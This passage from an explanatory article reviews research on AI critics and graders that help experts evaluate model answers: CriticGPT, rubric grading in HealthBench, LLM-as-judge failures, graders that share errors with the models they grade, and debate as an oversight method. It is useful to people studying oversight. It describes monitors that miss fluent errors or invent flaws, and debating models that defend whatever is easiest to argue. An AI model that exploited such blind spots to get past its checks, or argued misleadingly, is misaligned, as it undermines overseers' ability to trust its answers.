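| Critic, which points out possible flaws | Decides which flaws are real | The critic doesn't mention it, and the expert looks only at what the critic marked |
| Rubric grader, which checks the answer against a list of criteria | Writes the criteria in advance | No criterion covers food, or the grader misapplies the one that does |
| Unaided grader, which judges the answer by itself | Checks a sample, at most | The grader also treats the advice as correct |

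### Critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries and showed the criticisms to paid labellers. Labellers who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who did not. In summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading, they also found the intended flaw 50% more often.

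However, labellers who had the model's help seem to have found fewer flaws by themselves. For every 100 flaws that unaided labellers reported, helped labellers reported about 150, but about 100 of those came from the model and only about 50 were their own. The model may have listed the flaws they would have found anyway. But if they searched less because they had a list, they became more likely to miss flaws that the model had missed.

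OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers then rated critiques of that code, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT. Because the raters knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

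CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than programmers hired to review the code, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each task. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. An earlier rater had already noticed those bugs, so this result is weak evidence about errors that every rater misses. The critics also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had called "flawless", which is more relevant to fluent errors.

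The cost was invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also made more false or petty complaints. To control this trade-off, the system generated 28 samples for each answer and chose the critique with the highest value of

score = predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which tends to raise recall and lower precision.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they mainly improved precision. People with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Unlike a programmer, a pharmacist can't run code to test an alleged error, so she may spend more time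 on false alarms.

### Critiques that contain fluent errors

Experts often find it harder to say what is wrong with an answer than to notice that it is wrong. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected correct and flawed solutions in several fields and had experts mark the errors. They also measured how well experts did on some of the material, and used a language model to judge whether an expert's description of an error matched the reference description.

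| Material | Flawed items that experts recognised | Errors that experts described correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical answers (one clinician) | 44% | 34% |
| Sentences in legal arguments (one expert) | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban, an invented language (one expert) | 87% | 87% |

The researchers chose medical questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, so the first row is a poor guide to everyday answers. Almost all the models did better than the single clinician on this set, but every model did clearly worse than the expert on Lojban. A critic is therefore likely to help much more in some subjects than in others. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may now match the expert on Lojban.

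A critic can also be right that an answer is wrong but give a false reason. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 argue for and against a proposed solution to each of 648 programming problems. Programmers found faults in 323 of the arguments that reached the right verdict. A programmer's account of what was wrong with an argument matched the reference 60% of the time when the verdict was wrong, but only 26% of the time when the verdict was right and the reasoning was faulty. Some of these arguments may have been ambiguous, but people also frequently overlooked subtle faults in them.

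A critic might reject the alendronate answer because "food makes the tablet too strong". The pharmacist knows that the breakfast advice is wrong, so she may accept the comment without noticing that it gets the effect of food backwards. A model trained on that comment may learn to warn patients about an overdose instead of an ineffective dose.

Some experts accept critiques they cannot judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist accepted four criticisms of the same paper despite lacking expertise in the analysis, and wrote of three of them, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable."

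Showing raters the same critique can make their ratings more alike. In a small feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four ratings in each group, the narrower spread could be due to chance, but the critique may have anchored its readers. Experts should therefore record an initial rating before they see any critique.

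Planted mistakes can test both adjudicators and experts who use a critic. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos alone and then with AI scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points. The researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention planted errors. They left out errors that experts could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. An expert programme should include such errors, since it hires experts to catch them.

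### Why accurate advice did not help radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues tested how professionals use advice that is usually better than their own judgement. 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was an image classifier that gave the probability of each abnormality without explanation. They measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

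The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's judgement would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they were no more accurate than without the AI. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the gap between their estimates and the specialists' opinion by 4%.

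In the average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure, and when the radiologist was already confident that an abnormality was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own although both came partly from the same X-ray. In simplified form, their model is

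odds after advice = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

where b is 1 for someone who gives the AI full weight and less than 1 for someone who gives it too little. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray convinces a radiologist that the odds of disease are 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI's evidence also favours disease by 4 to 1, but only because of the same shadow. It adds nothing new, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. A radiologist who treats it as independent and gives it full weight arrives at 16 to 1, or 94%. One who gives it half weight (b = 0.5) arrives at 8 to 1, or 89%, which is still too high. In this model, giving the AI too little weight can never make advice harmful by itself, but counting the same evidence twice can.

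A pharmacist and a language model can also rely on the same evidence. If both use the general rule that tablets are gentler on the stomach with food, the model's approval of the breakfast advice should not make her more confident. But a language model can give reasons and sources for her to check, so she may be better able than the radiologists to see what its approval is based on.

Because the radiologists combined the evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly supports dividing work between a model and crowd workers. The model was more accurate than any form of human rating in the study when it was confident, but people did better when it was unsure. The model was confident on most items, so dividing them this way would save a lot of labour.

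A model can rate a fluent error as correct with high confidence. If a programme sends experts only the low-confidence items, a pharmacist will never see such an error, for example an answer that wrongly recommends taking alendronate with breakfast. The programme should therefore also send experts a random sample of the high-confidence items.

### Grading against an expert's rubric

A model, like a lay rater, can grade answers using an expert's rubric. To validate the model's grading, developers have experts apply the same criteria to the same answers, then compare the verdicts. In HealthBench, the grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated OpenAI's validation on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. The grader's agreement with physicians had a macro-F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians' agreement with one another.

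Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met". In an invented example, a physician and a grader judge 100 criteria, each describing something a good answer should include.

| | Grader says met | Grader says not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician says met | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| Physician says not met | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

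F1 for "met" is 2 × 66 ÷ (77 + 76), or 0.86. F1 for "not met" is 2 × 13 ÷ (23 + 24), or 0.55. Their average is 0.71, about the same as GPT-4.1's score.

The grader matches the physician on 79 criteria. A grader that always answered "met" would match on 77, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44, so macro-F1 is much better than percent agreement at exposing a grader that approves everything. But the grader in the table has a macro-F1 of 0.71 and still misses ten of the 23 failures.

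Such a grader also makes models look more alike than they are. It flags 57% of real failures and wrongly flags 14% of the criteria that an answer meets. If one model fails 23% of criteria and another fails 40%, the grader will report failure rates of about 24% and 31%. A gap of 17 percentage points shrinks to seven. Developers can correct for this with

true failure rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

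provided that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both models.

GPT-4.1 could score higher than physicians without knowing more than they do. If each physician gives the typical verdict on 85% of criteria and departs from it at random on the rest, two physicians will agree 74.5% of the time. A grader that always gave the typical verdict would agree with each of them 85% of the time, even if it knew nothing they didn't. A grader that agreed with physicians about 74.5% of the time would be about as reliable as a single physician.

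Agnoli and colleagues used the grader to assess Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of Overviews made it. That figure excludes harmful claims that no physician had foreseen.

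The 3,000 examples used for validation came from HealthBench, not from Overviews. The researchers' own coders had no clinical training, so they could not check whether GPT-4.1 graded Overviews equally well. A few hundred judgements by physicians would have tested this.

The researchers did check a separate classifier, which judged whether the pages cited in an Overview supported its statements. They disagreed with 19 of 100 verdicts, and in 16 of those the classifier had rejected a statement they considered supported. Since most of the classifier's mistakes went in the same direction, they would not have averaged out in a larger sample. The researchers therefore corrected the overall rate and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of cited statements.

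OpenAI also validated an automatic grader for GDPval, its 2025 test of work tasks from 44 occupations. Specialists compared finished pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. The grader agreed with specialists 66% of the time, while specialists agreed with one another 71% of the time. Neither figure is corrected for chance. If chance agreement is about 50%, the specialists were 21 percentage points above it and the grader 16.

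### Grading without an expert

Model graders without an expert's criteria have a weaker record in specialist subjects. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of answers to 25 requests in their field. Specialists and model graders preferred the same answer 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. GDPval suggests that specialists may agree with each other only a little more often than this, so part of the disagreement may not be due to grader error. The study also used models that are now old.

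*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models could tell if medical answers were complete, using 540 answers from *MedExpert* and 1,281 from HealthBench. The models' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, so the worst did no better than guessing. Even with the models' help, clinicians would have had to review 90% to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

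Other measures, such as F1, can overstate how useful the same graders are. The best F1 for finding incomplete answers was 0.83 on HealthBench and 0.52 on *MedExpert*. A grader that called every answer incomplete would have scored 0.87 and 0.51, because 77% of the HealthBench answers and 34% of the *MedExpert* answers were incomplete. Giving the graders examples and telling them to search for missing information mostly made them flag more answers. On one HealthBench scale, these changes raised GPT-5 Mini's recall from 39% to 57%, while its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

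Even when a model grader and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the model's was a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Between 50% and 81% of the graders' false alarms were about gaps that clinicians considered unimportant.

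These results are much worse than GPT-5's in Cecil and Freedman's study, where adjudicators upheld about 90% of its flags. The tasks differ, since a false statement can contradict a source, whereas an omission matters only if the patient needs the missing information. DeLucia and colleagues also used two models from 2024 and a small one from 2025, so the strongest current models might do better.

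Graders can also overlook bad answers when most answers are good. *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with ratings from people who had built summarisation systems. The table shows how well GPT-4 found the summaries that these developers had rated 3 or lower out of 5.

| Quality rated | Share of poor summaries | Precision | Recall |
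|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 79% | 48% |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 65% | 71% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 52% | 43% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 44% | 69% |

Consistency is the closest of the four criteria to factual accuracy, and GPT-4 missed 29% of the inconsistent summaries even though it was given the article. Averaging the ratings of three strong models raised the F1 for finding inconsistent summaries only from 0.69 to 0.72. A panel of three weaker models did no better than its best member. GPT-4 is long out of date, but developers can apply the same test to any grader by reporting precision and recall on the poor answers separately.

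A model grader may also give different verdicts on the same item. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three models three times each on the same items with the same instructions. Each model's agreement with itself had an alpha of 0.33 to 0.79 when the models judged whether summaries were consistent with their sources, and 0.27 to 0.56 when they compared chatbot conversations. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

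Turning off randomness in a model's output makes its verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. The best model's balanced accuracy on summaries (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent ones) was 79.4% in a typical run and 79.2% without randomness. The majority verdict of three runs reached 80.6%. Repeated runs can remove some occasional errors, but a grader that has learned the wrong rule about alendronate will apply it in most runs.

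### Errors that the grader shares with the model

A language model used as a grader may miss an error because it has learned the same mistake as the model it grades. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticise them, and expected it to detect as a critic any mistake it could detect as a writer. It is therefore likely to miss as a critic the mistakes it cannot detect as a writer. Different models can also share mistakes if they were trained on similar text.

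Suppose model X makes 20 errors and model Y makes 15. A grader misses every error it would make itself and catches 80% of the others. It shares 10 of X's errors and none of Y's, so it reports 8 errors for X and 12 for Y, which wrongly ranks X above Y. Validating the grader on other models' answers would not have revealed the problem, because its recall there would be close to 80%.

DeLucia and colleagues describe a related problem in their own data. They had GPT-4.1 apply physicians' criteria to decide which HealthBench answers were complete. Other models that applied the same criteria reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 against its labels. On *MedExpert*, where clinicians had recorded the omissions themselves, the same method scored 0.50 to 0.51. Part of the drop may have occurred because models had to write the criteria for *MedExpert*. They still excluded the high HealthBench scores, because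 agreement between two model graders does not show that either agrees with clinicians.

None of these studies counted how many errors a grader shared with the model it graded. A programme can measure this overlap by having experts find errors in the evaluated model's answers, then checking how many the grader catches. It has to repeat the check when either model changes. Using a grader from another developer may reduce the overlap. For the alendronate question, giving the grader the patient leaflet should help more, because the grader can then check the breakfast advice against a source instead of relying on what it has learned.

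### Answers that no available expert can check

All these checks assume that some expert can recognise a correct answer, but perhaps nobody can do so for a research proof of several hundred pages. Mathematicians have already faced this problem. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof combined a long text with large computer calculations. After years of work, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led a project to verify the proof formally, which finished in 2014.

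In formal verification, the author writes the theorem and the proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A fluent argument with a gap will fail. The program does not check whether the theorem means what its readers think it means. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, 1 divided by 0 is defined as 0, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers. Someone who forgets this may state a true theorem that is not the one they intended, so mathematicians still have to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Formal verification cannot check the alendronate answer, because no set of axioms determines how food affects a drug.

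A panel of specialists can cover more subjects than one person, but it may miss errors that show up only when chapters checked by different specialists are read together. One specialist might approve a result that holds only for finite groups, while another approves a later chapter that applies it to an infinite group. The panel should therefore make somebody responsible for checking that each result is used only under the conditions in which it was proved, though the panel will still miss any false claim that all its members believe.

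Raters can also check a long argument step by step. Recchia and colleagues describe a published dataset in which people judged 800,000 steps in models' solutions to mathematical problems. A model trained with such feedback solved 78% of difficult competition problems, substantially more than one trained only on whether final answers were right. However, small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 200 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 13%. If exactly one of the 200 steps is wrong, checking 50 at random would miss it 75% of the time. Even checking every step doesn't reveal a case missing from the proof.

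Other methods use models to make an argument easier to check. In a debate, two models try to expose flaws in each other's claims, and a less capable judge decides between them. This should favour the truth if false claims are easier to attack than to defend. Recchia and colleagues warn that this advantage may shrink on harder questions, where judges rely more on how fluent an argument sounds and a model may defend whichever answer is easiest to argue for. In a prover–verifier game, a model learns to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. In experiments on primary-school mathematics, this made explanations easier to check but modestly reduced accuracy, and such problems are far simpler than research proofs. With both methods, a claim goes unchecked if neither the models nor the judge question it.

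Researchers can test such methods on questions that experts can answer but the judges cannot. For example, lay raters could use a debate between two models to decide whether answers about medicines are correct, and pharmacists could then check the raters' decisions. The pharmacists should also check the raters' reasons, because if lay raters regularly reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, researchers would have little basis for trusting the method on a proof that no expert can check.
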